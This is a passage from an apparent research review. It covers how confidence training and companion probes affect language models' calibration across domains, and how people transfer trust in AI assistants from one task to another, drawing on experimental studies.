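| GSM8K | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| TriviaQA | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| All three | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

Every kind of training lowered the calibration error on every set, and training on MMLU-Pro lowered it more on TriviaQA than training on TriviaQA itself did. But the starting errors were unusually large. To get an even spread of agreement levels, Steyvers and colleagues discarded many questions on which all ten replies agreed, which are mostly ones the model gets right. GPT-4.1-mini answered only 21% of the remaining GSM8K questions correctly. The three sets were therefore all hard in a similar way, which makes it easier for training on one to help with another.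 Training on TriviaQA also improved calibration on GSM8K but cut accuracy there from 21% to 6%.

For a stricter test, they trained the model on all three sets and tried it on medical questions (MetaMedQA), legal questions (LegalBench) and questions about popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Test set | Accuracy before training | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
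| LegalBench | 58% | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| MetaMedQA | 69% | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| TruthfulQA | 81% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The gains in calibration on law and medicine were statistically significant, but the worsening on TruthfulQA was not. A second model, Llama 3.1 70B, showed the same pattern. Its calibration error fell more in law (0.34 to 0.08) and medicine (0.27 to 0.09), and rose by a similar amount on TruthfulQA (0.08 to 0.18). Since the error on TruthfulQA rose in both models, chance is not a very convincing explanation.

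A better explanation may be that training on three hard sets lowered GPT-4.1-mini's confidence, which helps where accuracy is 58% or 69% but can do harm where it is 81%. Before training, the model gave nearly all its answers a confidence around 90%. A model that always stated 91% would have had almost the same calibration errors that Steyvers and colleagues measured (within 0.01 on five of the six sets and within 0.05 on GSM8K), so the original model's error depended almost entirely on how hard the set was. As with RLCR on CommonsenseQA, calibration got worse on the easiest set while discrimination improved.

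Training that only discourages high confidence can improve calibration on other tasks. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, fine-tuned models to spread probability as evenly over possible answers as they could while still learning the right ones. Their method, CALM, changes the model's token probabilities, not the confidence it writes out. They trained four older open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on general instructions and tested them on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and other subjects. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell for all four models, including from 0.178 to 0.105 for a version of Llama 3.1. A temperature fitted to other data after fine-tuning and then applied to the same questions raised the Llama model's ECE to 0.251.

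CALM did no better when Jin and colleagues trained it on the same kind of multiple-choice questions as in the test. ECE was about the same for two of the models and much higher for the other two (0.175 for Llama and 0.253 for Mistral, against 0.105 and 0.082 after general training). Mistral's accuracy also dropped from 60% to 52%. The improvement evidently did not come from learning which multiple-choice answers were doubtful. When Jin and colleagues moved CALM from PopQA's little-known facts to TriviaQA, with free-form answers in both, the average error fell only from 0.085 to 0.067, since the models were already fairly well calibrated there.

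### Rating one answer and comparing two

Steyvers and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1-mini on their comparison task, in which it chose between two questions. If rating and comparing drew on the same estimate of correctness, training on one should improve the other, but it mostly didn't. After training in comparison, the model's ratings of single medical answers were no better (AUROC 0.69, compared with 0.71 before). After training in rating, its comparisons agreed with the sampled votes no more often than before on any of the three new sets.

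It is unsurprising that training on comparisons did not improve calibration, because the exercises contain no percentages to learn from. The failure to improve discrimination is more informative. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns two separate routines instead of two ways to express one underlying signal. The one exception was that, after training in rating, the model more often picked the medical question that it went on to answer correctly (74% of the time, up from 66%).

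Training a model on both rating its confidence and making comparisons gave better confidence ratings in new domains than training on rating alone. In law, GPT-4.1-mini's expected calibration error fell to 0.15 with the combined training, compared with 0.20 with rating alone, and Llama's fell to 0.03, compared with 0.08. But the combined training did not improve Llama's comparisons, so training on more than one task doesn't reliably produce a general skill.

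### Reasoning tasks and retrieval tasks

*Confidence is Not Universal*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, separates tasks that require the model to reason its way to an answer from tasks that require it to retrieve or copy information. Confidence training on one reasoning task carried over to other reasoning tasks, often improving calibration without reducing accuracy. The trained models also began to vary the length of their reasoning with their confidence and to check their own work. Training on retrieval tasks likewise carried over to other retrieval tasks, but training on either kind of task made both calibration and accuracy worse on the other kind.

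The proposed explanation is that confidence means different things in the two families. Suppose the pharmacist gives her assistant the full supplier contract and asks whether she can terminate early. The assistant might have a 90% chance of finding the relevant clause and, once it has, a 60% chance of interpreting it correctly, so its chance of a right answer is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. A model that has only practised finding passages might state 90%, and one that has only practised reasoning from given facts might state 60%. *Confidence is Not Universal* separates the two uncertainties in the training examples and reports that ordinary fine-tuning then carries over between the families.

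Other experiments only partly agree with this. The loss of accuracy on GSM8K after training on TriviaQA seems to show that training on one family can harm performance on the other, although recalling trivia from memory differs from copying out of a text. But RLCR improved calibration in competition mathematics after training on HotpotQA. HotpotQA may belong to both families, since its questions require the model to find two facts and then combine them. Some of the harm may also come from something other than the meaning of confidence. Damani and colleagues' mathematics model lost accuracy on other tasks largely because it tended to answer with numbers, and a single instruction removed most of the loss.

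### A separate network that learns from the same attempts

Training a separate network to judge a model's answers can't damage those answers, because it doesn't change the model. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, first trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 mathematics problems with the ordinary correctness reward. For each solution the model wrote during training, they saved the model's hidden states and whether the final answer was right. They then trained a small separate network to predict correctness from the hidden states, using the solutions in the order the model had produced them. They call the method CoCal, for companion confidence calibration.

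After training the network on mathematics in this way, Ni and colleagues tested it on five sets of factual questions. One version of CoCal learns from right-or-wrong labels, and the other uses the problem's success rate as the target for each right answer. The table shows ECE for the success-rate version and AUROC for the label version, the figures that Ni and colleagues emphasise for the factual questions. "Agreement" among ten sampled answers requires no confidence training.

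| Method | ECE, mathematics | ECE, factual questions | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.105 | 0.354 | 0.857 | 0.666 |
| Token probability | 0.172 | 0.559 | 0.843 | 0.717 |
| Agreement | 0.129 | 0.322 | 0.904 | 0.739 |
| CoCal | 0.103 | 0.104 | 0.896 | 0.726 |

CoCal stayed calibrated because its confidence fell along with accuracy. On three of the factual sets, the model was right 32%, 34% and 57% of the time, and CoCal's average confidence was 35%, 33% and 44%, respectively. RLCR's average confidence was about 60% in mathematics and 62% on factual questions, although the RLCR model's accuracy fell from 54% to 31%.

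The early stages of training seem to matter. A network with the same design and kind of targets, but trained only on answers from the finished model, had an ECE of 0.176 on the factual questions. Ni and colleagues suggest that a model's early attempts contain many errors that later become rare, and that the network learns more about what errors look like by training on them.

In their experiments, RLCR also lowered accuracy in mathematics by about ten points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, whereas Damani and colleagues saw almost no loss. The two teams used different base models and training problems, so the size of the loss may depend on both. CoCal avoids this loss, but it requires access to hidden states and does not improve the percentage that the model itself writes. A user of a closed model would benefit only if the developer displayed the network's figure.

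### Is there one internal signal of correctness?

CoCal's success in a new domain suggests that a model's hidden states may distinguish right answers from wrong ones in much the same way in every subject. Researchers study this with linear probes. They save the hidden state at a fixed point in each graded answer, such as the last token, then fit the probe's weights on some of the answers and test it on the rest. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the further a state lies in that direction, the higher the estimated probability that the answer is correct. If a single direction worked in every subject, it would be a general signal of correctness, sometimes called a truth direction.

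A probe that predicts mistakes in one subject may rely on a feature specific to that subject. If the assistant makes more mistakes about rare drugs, a probe trained on drug questions could do well by detecting rare drug names. That would not help it predict mistakes in contract law.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* gives evidence that hidden states hold more information about correctness than models' stated confidence does. The study trained separate probes for factual, mathematical and logical questions in five open models. The best probes had a higher AUROC than the confidence the models stated after answering, by 0.10 on factual questions, 0.07 on mathematical ones and 0.15 on logical ones. Their ECE was also lower, by 0.06 to 0.18, but this comparison favours the probes because the study kept the proportion of right answers the same in the training and test data.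 A probe could therefore learn the overall accuracy, which was not available to the model. The signal was clearest in the middle layers and often weaker in the last ones.

The study also trained a predictor that uses the hidden state before the model starts its answer to imitate the probe that uses the hidden state afterwards. This predictor recovered much of the later probe's calibration advantage and carried over to new datasets in the same domain. The reported transfer is limited to that domain. It shows that the probes had learned more than the quirks of one dataset, but it is not evidence that factual recall shares a signal with mathematics or logic.

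Damani and colleagues' probe did poorly outside HotpotQA, but this is weak evidence against a general signal because a better probe might carry over. The ECE of their probe rose from 0.10 on HotpotQA to 0.38 on the six other datasets. On CommonsenseQA, its ECE was 0.81 although 91% of answers were right, which is possible only if its average estimate was below 30%. Even on HotpotQA, the probe barely beat chance at ranking answers, so it had hardly any signal to carry over. It also read only the final layer, which may have been a poor choice given where *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* found the clearest signal.

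CoCal provides the best evidence for a general signal. Its AUROC fell from 0.896 in mathematics to 0.726 on factual questions, but agreement among ten answers, which requires no training on mathematics, fell almost as much, from 0.904 to 0.739. Right and wrong factual answers were apparently harder to tell apart by any method, and the AUROC of CoCal's network fell little beyond what this difficulty explains. Because the network has four layers and is not a linear probe, this result doesn't show that the signal lies along a single direction.

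The general signal might just be how consistently the model would answer if asked again. Steyvers and colleagues found that when GPT-4.1-mini compared two questions, it was often better at picking the one on which its sampled answers agreed more than the one it would get right. Consistency means the same thing in every subject, but its relation to truth varies. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception may repeat it every time. On TruthfulQA, the untrained model picked the question it answered correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

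Research on people suggests that the ability to judge one's own answers may carry over in part. Steyvers and colleagues cite brain-imaging work in which some regions of the prefrontal cortex carried confidence signals specific to one kind of task and others carried signals common to several. A language model could have a similar mix of specific and shared signals, which would explain why training on two tasks at once helps somewhat but does not remove the gap between them.

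### How the findings could fit together

Many of these results make sense if a model has a fairly general internal signal g, but the chance of a right answer at a given level of g differs between domains:

log-odds of a right answer = α × g + β

Here α is positive, and both α and β depend on the domain. Answers with a higher g are then more likely to be right in every domain, so g can still be used to rank them. But a model that has learned to turn g into a percentage in one domain has learned that domain's α and β, and its percentages will be wrong elsewhere. RLCR fits this description because its AUROC stayed stable outside HotpotQA while its ECE was much larger. The sets on which training improved discrimination but worsened calibration fit it too. An assistant trained on medical questions could then still show the pharmacist which contract answers to check first, even though its 90% and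 60% would both be inaccurate.

This formula does not predict CoCal's steady calibration unless the signal CoCal uses happens to have similar values of α and β for mathematics and factual questions. CoCal's training may have helped, since it included problems of very different difficulty and attempts from every stage of learning. The failure to transfer between rating and comparing is also compatible with a common signal, because training may adjust only how the model turns the signal into a particular kind of reply. A new kind of reply would then need its own training. The harm between reasoning and retrieval is harder to explain with a common signal. It suggests at least two signals, one for whether the model has found the right information and one for whether it has used that information correctly.

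A direct test would train one network like CoCal's on mathematics and another on factual questions, then compare how well they rank the same factual answers. If they did about equally well, the signal would be general, and a few marked answers might be enough to correct the percentages from the network trained on mathematics. If the network trained on factual questions did much better, part of the signal would be specific to the domain, and adjusting the other network's percentages could not recover it.

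## How much trust people carry from one task to the next

Like a developer with a borrowed recalibration map, a person who uses one assistant for several tasks has to decide how much the evidence from one task applies to another. The pharmacist could judge the assistant afresh on contracts, or she could assume that an assistant this good on drugs must be good on contracts too. Experiments suggest that people do something in between, though how much trust they carry over is hard to determine.

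### One assistant, three tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 240 US adults used a simulated assistant for three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning one-day trips and answering questions about images. Each task had ten items. The researchers scripted the assistant to answer correctly on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the travel items and 90% of the image questions. All six task orders occurred equally often.

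At the start of a task, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to be right on the next item, and stated how confident they were in their own ability. For each item, they chose to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, even if they hadn't used it, and stated their belief again. Everyone therefore got ten pieces of evidence about the assistant per task.

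Belief carryover is how much a person's final belief about the assistant on one task affects their starting belief on the next. Biswas and colleagues estimated it from the 480 changes of task, two per person, adjusting for the task, its position in the order and each person's general level of belief. A final belief 10 points higher predicted a starting belief about 3 points higher on the next task (slope 0.296, standard error 0.043).

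Suppose two people finish the same task, one believing that the assistant is right 90% of the time and the other believing 40%. The 50-point gap between their estimates shrinks to about 15 points (50 × 0.296) at the start of the next task, before either has seen the assistant answer anything on it.

Participants had little besides their experience with the previous task on which to base their expectations for a new one. Among people who finished the previous task with the same belief about the assistant's accuracy, average starting beliefs for the three new tasks differed by less than 3 points, although the assistant's true accuracy on those tasks differed by up to 60 points.

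### How fast people change their minds

Carryover does more damage if people are slow to correct it. Biswas and colleagues compared each change of belief with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. Their benchmark treats a starting belief as if it came from n₀ imagined earlier answers. A person who starts at 60% with n₀ = 4 believes as if she had already seen four answers, 2.4 of them right. If m is her belief before answer number t, and f is 1 when that answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, her belief should change by

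change = (f − m) / (n₀ + t)

A right first answer should raise her belief by (1 − 0.6) / 5 = 0.08, to 68%. A wrong one should lower it by 0.6 / 5 = 0.12, to 48%.

To find n₀, the researchers asked people at the start of each task what they would believe if the next answer turned out right, and if it turned out wrong. The gap between the two replies equals 1 / (n₀ + 1), so someone who replies 68% and 48% has a gap of 0.2 and an n₀ of 4.

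People changed their trust in the right direction, but only about half as much as the benchmark (0.52 times the Bayesian change). The person in the example would go from 60% to about 64% after a right answer, or to about 54% after a wrong one. On the grammar task, where three answers in ten were right, the full Bayesian changes would take her from 60% to (2.4 + 3) / 14 ≈ 39%. With changes about half that size, she would finish at about 49%, well above the true 30%, and carry that belief into the next task.

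Psychologists have long called this pattern conservatism, but the method may produce some of it. The benchmark is based on people's predictions of their own reactions, so they could fall short of it because they overestimate how much one answer would sway them. Errors in measuring n₀ also tend to push the slope below 1. Many people's hypothetical replies were inconsistent, so under the strictest quality checks Biswas and colleagues could use only 3,430 changes of belief, about half of the total. Looser checks gave slopes of 0.47 to 0.49.

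### From belief to reliance

When people's belief about the assistant was 10 points higher, their odds of letting it answer the next item were about 20% higher. At that rate, the 15-point gap between the two people above would raise a 50% chance of delegating to 57%. When people's confidence in their own ability was 10 points higher and their belief about the assistant was the same, their odds of delegating were about 14% lower.

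Delegation also varied by task. At the same stated belief, the odds of delegating were more than three times as high for image questions as for grammar items, the same difference as a 65-point change in belief. Biswas and colleagues did not match the tasks for difficulty, so people may have delegated image questions more often because they found them harder to answer alone. The researchers also did not assign beliefs at random, so the link between belief and delegation could partly reflect other differences between people.

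### How much of the carryover is real

Some people think well of AI whatever the task, so they finish one task and start the next with a high opinion of the assistant, even if no trust carries over. These differences between people were large in this experiment. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with a starting belief about 8 points higher. Two people who differ by two points on that scale would therefore start about 17 points apart, slightly more than the starting gap between the two people who had finished the previous task at 90% and 40%.

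The main model adjusts for each person's general level but assumes that this level is unrelated to their final belief on the previous task, which is very unlikely. As a further check, Biswas and colleagues added measures of AI literacy and of how much people enjoy thinking, and the slope didn't change. They did not add the trust scale, which predicted starting beliefs much more strongly.

A stricter analysis in their appendix compares each person only with herself. It tests whether people whose final belief was higher in the second task than in the first also had a higher starting belief in the third task than in the second. The slope falls to 0.04 and is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

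This estimate is probably too low. Suppose someone happens to start the second task with an unusually high belief. Because people update slowly, she will tend to finish that task with a high belief too, so her final belief appears to have risen. She will probably start the third task with a more ordinary belief, so her starting belief appears to have fallen. This chance variation makes carryover look weaker than it is, and the distortion can be large with only two changes of task per person.

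The random order of the tasks avoids both problems, because chance decided whether a person came to a new task from the 90% task or the 30% task. Coming from the 90% task rather than the 30% task raised the starting belief on the new task by about 5 points. Combining two of the published regressions suggests that final beliefs on the 90% and 30% tasks differed by roughly 33 points, so about a sixth of that gap carried over.

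| Comparison | Rise in starting belief per 10 points of final belief on the previous task |
|---|---|
| All participants pooled | 4.3 |
| Adjusted for each person's general level (main model) | 3.0 |
| Based on the random order of tasks | about 1.6 |
| Each person compared only with herself | 0.4 |

The people who finished at 90% and 40% would start the next task 15 points apart. Based on the evidence from random order, about 8 of those points would come from what they had seen, and the rest from how they regard AI in general.

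Even this estimate has a weakness, because the researchers tied each accuracy level to one task. The assistant always did badly on grammar and well on images. Participants may have drawn strong conclusions from its poor grammar results because grammar seems basic for a system that writes. If so, a 30% score on trip planning would have had less effect. Biswas and colleagues defend the design by arguing that each person has to experience several accuracy levels. Randomly assigning the three levels to the three tasks for each participant would have met that requirement and also separated accuracy from task.

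### Would a rational person start afresh?

Biswas and colleagues treat a slope of zero as the rational benchmark because the tasks are unrelated and the assistant's accuracy differs between them. But a well-built system may be better than a poor one at many tasks. If so, its record on one task is evidence of how well it will do on the next, and people would be wrong to ignore it.

A hierarchical Bayesian model shows how much carryover is justified. It treats an assistant's accuracy on a task as the sum of three parts:

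accuracy on a task = μ + g + d

Here μ is the average accuracy of assistants in general, which for simplicity is the same for every task. The part g is how much better or worse this assistant is across all tasks, and d is how much better or worse it is on this task in particular. If g varies between assistants with variance τ², and d varies with variance δ², then accuracy on any two tasks has the correlation

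ρ = τ² / (τ² + δ²)

Answers on the old task give information about the new one only through g. With bell-shaped distributions for g and d, the best starting belief for the new task is

starting belief = μ + ρ × (final belief on the old task − μ)

The slope is therefore ρ, whether the person has seen ten answers or a thousand, because her final belief already reflects how much evidence she had. With μ = 60% and ρ = 0.3, someone who finished at 90% should start the next task at 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 69%, and someone who finished at 40% should start at 60 − 0.3 × 20 = 54%, a gap of 15 points, as in the experiment. Ignoring the first task is right only if ρ is zero, meaning that an assistant that does well on one task is no more likely to do well on another. A slope of 0.3 is a mistake only if the true correlation is clearly different from 0.3.

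Within the experiment, carryover did mislead people. Everyone saw the 30%, 60% and 90% accuracy levels once each, so the remaining tasks averaged 45% accuracy after the 90% task and 75% after the 30% task. Someone who knew this would have lowered her expectations after a high-accuracy task. Participants didn't know it, and they may have learned from using real software to raise their expectations instead.

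A hierarchical Bayesian would also revise ρ after each task. If she has seen the assistant do very well on images and very badly on grammar, she has reason to think that its accuracy varies a lot between tasks, and she should carry over less to the third task than she did to the second. The published regressions fit a single slope to both changes of task, so they can't show whether people learned this, though the same data could.

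A single ρ for every pair of tasks is a simplification. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, modelled trust in robots with a correlation that depends on how alike two tasks are:

correlation = exp(−(**x** − **x′**)ᵀ **M** (**x** − **x′**))

The vectors **x** and **x′** describe the tasks in numbers, and the fitted matrix **M** sets how much each feature counts. The correlation is 1 for identical descriptions and falls towards 0 as they diverge. This model and two related ones predicted people's trust on unseen tasks better than models with one overall level of trust.

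Soh and colleagues developed the models after an experiment in which 32 people watched a household robot and a simulated self-driving car succeed or fail at two tasks each. People's trust changed more for other tasks in the same category than for tasks in a different one. Soh and colleagues also report that trust transferred between categories, because the average change there was above zero. But they measured only the size of each change, not its direction, so random variation in people's ratings would also have produced an average above zero.

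### Early errors and late errors

People carry their current belief into the next task, so it matters whether that belief depends on the order of the answers they have seen. An ideal Bayesian estimating a fixed accuracy reaches the same belief whatever the order. If her prior counts as much as four answers (n₀ = 4), the first answer has a weight of 1/5 when it arrives and the tenth has a weight of 1/14, so early answers move her belief most. But each later answer reduces the weight of the earlier ones, and after ten answers they all count equally. Large early changes in belief are therefore not evidence of bias, which has to come from people who see the same answers in different orders and end up with different beliefs.

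Several experiments suggest that first impressions of an AI system last. Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, review a study in which people used an AI system that recognised activity in videos. Those who saw its weaknesses first relied more on themselves, while those who saw its strengths first thought better of it. In a related study, early errors reduced reliance permanently, while later errors reduced it only briefly. In another, on identifying insects and other arthropods, only people who knew the subject formed first impressions, perhaps because the others couldn't recognise errors. People can also form an impression before they see any output. In Chu and colleagues' own experiment, people agreed more with an interview-training system's output after reading that its model was advanced.

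Other evidence suggests that late errors reduce trust more than early ones. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images that an AI system had labelled for a military or a social-media task. Most groups saw one error, in which the system flagged something harmless as dangerous. Average trust, rated afterwards from 1 to 5, was 3.01 when the error came last and 3.11 when it came first. It was lowest, at 2.72, when the system made a severe error on the last image.

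These figures are weak evidence that errors do more harm because they come late. Trust after a minor error on the last image averaged 3.35, higher than the 3.27 across all the low-severity groups. Significant differences between individual groups appeared only in the military setting, where trust after a late severe error was lower than in groups with a minor error or none. The comparison that would isolate timing is between a severe error at the end and the same kind of error at the beginning, and Freel and colleagues list no significant difference there. They also cite two robot experiments with opposite results. In one, failure at the end of a task reduced trust most, while in the other, severe errors did the most damage at the beginning.

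The order of successes and failures had hardly any effect when people could see the whole record at once. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, recruited 900 people and analysed the replies of 810. Each person saw 24 sequences of eight successes and failures, attributed to an AI model, a human forecaster or dice, and decided after each sequence whether to count on a ninth success. Swapping the successes and failures in a mostly failing AI model's record raised the share of people who counted on it from just over 20% to about 80%. Reversing the order of the eight outcomes left the average for AI almost unchanged. If anything, people were slightly less willing to count on an AI model whose successes came late.

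Much of the conflict probably comes from when and how researchers measure trust. Freel and colleagues asked for one rating straight after the last image, when a late error was fresh and the system had had no chance to make up for it. Studies that track reliance item by item can detect the lasting effect of an early error, but after an error near the end, few decisions remain in which to detect one. Herold and colleagues' participants didn't have to remember anything, which removes one likely source of order effects. Results also vary with how severe the errors are and how much is at stake.

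Nobody in these experiments switched to a new task after the early or late error, so we can only infer how the error affects carryover. If the assistant makes a dangerous mistake about a drug, the mistake may strongly affect how the pharmacist reads its answer about the contract a minute later, but may hardly affect her reading if she turns to the contract a week later, after fifty more good answers.

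### When one system's failure counts against others

Distrust of one system can also carry over to another. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies of this effect, with 3,724 people. In one, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose state-funded home care fell from 56 to 32 hours a week. Half read that an algorithm had calculated her hours, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to get such calculations wrong in Kentucky. The average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The difference was about as large in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

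Longoni and colleagues trace the difference to a belief that algorithms are all much alike. In a further study, people rated algorithms as more alike than human officials (5.60 against 4.46 out of 7), and this rating statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected errors. Scores on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms made no difference. When the story added that the algorithms had little in common, the gap disappeared. These results show that distrust spreads further among algorithms than among people, but they don't measure how much a single failure reduces trust, because everyone in these comparisons read about a failure.

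Other studies describe similar spillovers. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) tested whether one algorithm's poor performance puts people off unrelated algorithms, and according to Biswas and colleagues it did. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) examined harmful acts instead of inaccurate answers. Participants held one AI system's behaviour against AI systems in general, and more so than they held one person's behaviour against people in general.

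The hierarchical model covers these cases too, if ρ stands for the correlation between two systems on the same task. People who think all algorithms are alike are assuming a high ρ. That is probably too high for government software because, as Longoni and colleagues point out, agencies buy their systems from different suppliers or build their own. A high ρ would be more reasonable for two chat assistants that run on the same underlying model.

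Distrust of one party doesn't necessarily spread to another working on the same job. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) combined data from 323 people who watched a human expert, in many cases with an AI assistant that helped correct any mistake. The settings were an ultrasound scan and academic advising. When the expert made an error, trust in the expert fell but trust in the assistant changed comparatively little, which is reasonable because the assistant had helped correct it.

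The pharmacist might read that another hospital's AI system recommended a fatal dose. The story should barely change how much she trusts her own system on drug interactions, because she has two weeks of checked answers to weigh against it. It could change her trust on contracts much more, since she has no such record there, even though the story concerns a different system and a different task.

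## How people infer where else a system will succeed

People expect a system's success to carry over to some tasks more than to others. Biswas and colleagues summarized belief carryover in a single slope of about 0.3, which doesn't capture these differences. A pharmacist who has seen her assistant get a hundred drug interactions right will expect it to know what warfarin is for. She may also reason that drug interactions are hard for most people, so an assistant that has mastered them should be able to handle a simple termination clause in a contract. Several studies have tested inferences like these and compared them with what language models can do.

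### When users choose the questions

A benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of questions. If p(x) is the share of question x in the test, and t(x) is 1 when the model answers x correctly and 0 when it doesn't, then

benchmark accuracy = Σₓ p(x) × t(x)

People who use a general assistant decide for themselves what to ask, partly according to what they think it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, therefore replace p(x) with h(x | f), the share of question x among the questions that people choose to ask model f:

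accuracy in use = Σₓ h(x | f) × t(x)

A better model gets more questions right, but it can also change which questions people ask. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Users of the first model soon notice its limits and ask it only about arithmetic, so all the answers they get are right. Users of the second conclude that it is good at mathematics in general. If they ask equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers are wrong.

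Users of the better model are worse off only if an unnoticed error harms them more than a right answer helps them. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and an unnoticed wrong answer is worth −c. For every three questions, one of each kind, users of the first model gain 1 and users of the second gain 2 − c, which is less than 1 only when c is greater than 1.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models when one correctly answers every question the other gets right, provided neither is always right or always wrong. This result is weak because it allows any pattern of questions, including one in which people ask the better model only questions it can't answer. How often reversals happen in practice depends on how people form their expectations.

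### Which answers change people's minds

Vafa and colleagues call the rule behind these expectations the human generalization function. It describes how likely a person thinks a model is to answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another. To measure it, they asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgments, with questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

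Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change people's beliefs, so the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small, old language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and then used more pairs of that kind. As a result, the full set of judgments contains far more changes of belief than random pairs would produce.

This result is compatible with the carryover that Biswas and colleagues found between unrelated tasks, although the two seem to conflict. A single answer moved beliefs about the same task by only a few points, so the carryover to another task would have been less than two points, which many people would report as no change. The effects of ten answers in a row can add up to a noticeable difference.

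The changes people did report followed a pattern. On 492 new pairs, BERT predicted whether most people would change their belief with an AUROC of 0.81. Predictions based only on whether the first answer was right reached 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. BERT predicted that a wrong answer would change beliefs about another question more often than a right answer would (46% against 32%). A wrong answer about chemistry lowers expectations about human metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom has no effect on expectations about arithmetic. A wrong answer to a very simple question about colour affects what people expect on a difficult chemistry question, but a right answer hardly does.

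Some of these inferences were wrong for Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023. People who saw it calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed on an almost identical one.

### Whether better models mislead people more

Vafa and colleagues report that larger models fit people's expectations better when errors are cheap, but worse when errors are costly. Their score for each answer combines the belief b that it will be right with the outcome y, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

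score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

A larger α gives more weight to wrong answers. Setting α = 1 represents a user who acts on any answer with at least a 50% chance of being right, and α = 99 represents one who requires 99%. The researchers average the score over pairs of questions and divide by the highest average the model could have reached. The beliefs are BERT's estimates of what people would think, since the researchers didn't ask anyone about these models. The table gives results for four of the eight models.

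| Model | User requires 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 has the best score at 50% and 90% but the worst at 99%, where the gap between best and worst is only 0.013. With α = 99, wrong answers determine nearly the whole score, so the score is close to 1 minus the average belief in the model's wrong answers. That belief was a little over 60% for every model. It was slightly higher for GPT-4, probably because it got the first question right more often, which raised expectations for the second.

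Dividing by the highest possible average also means the score doesn't reflect how often each model is wrong. If a weak model gets 60 of 100 questions wrong and a strong one gets 20 wrong, with average beliefs in those wrong answers of 61% and 62%, the strong model scores lower at α = 99. But a user whose chance of accepting each answer equals her belief in it would accept about 37 wrong answers from the weak model and 12 from the strong one. The study therefore shows that people were no better at anticipating GPT-4's errors than a weaker model's, but not that GPT-4 would have caused them more harm.

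### Judging AI by what people find hard

In the colour and chemistry example, people seem to judge a model as they would a student. Someone who can solve hard problems can presumably solve easy ones, and someone who gets an easy problem wrong is probably weak overall. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call this reasoning "human projection" when people apply it to AI. In *Human Learning about AI*, they tested it with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They defined a problem's difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong, based on about 40 answers per problem.

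ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the problems in August 2023. It got about one in five wrong at every level of difficulty, including among problems that nearly all adults solved. The researchers then asked 911 people to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved each of ten problems, and 222 others to do the same for a randomly chosen person. Accurate estimates earned a small bonus.

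| | Another person | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 64% | 80% |
| Estimate for the easiest problems | about 85% | about 90% |
| Estimate for the hardest problems | about 30% | about 65% |
| Change in estimate per point of difficulty | −0.65 | −0.32 |

People's average estimate of ChatGPT's accuracy was almost exactly right, but they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Its actual accuracy may have fallen slightly with difficulty. The published regression implies a slope of about −0.1 on the same scale, with a standard error of about 0.1, so the true slope was probably negative or close to zero, but shallower than people thought.

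The slope for ChatGPT is half that for people, which might suggest that participants only half believed that problems hard for people are also hard for ChatGPT. They might instead have considered ChatGPT better at mathematics in general. Among participants who judged other people, the most optimistic tenth had a slope of −0.35, almost the same as the slope for ChatGPT.

Difficulty also affected how much people learned from a single result. After stating their belief about whether ChatGPT would solve one hard problem, participants saw whether it had solved a different problem, from the easiest or hardest tenth of problems. Their belief rose by about 13 points more when ChatGPT solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one, and fell by about 5 points more when it failed on an easy problem than when it failed on a hard one.

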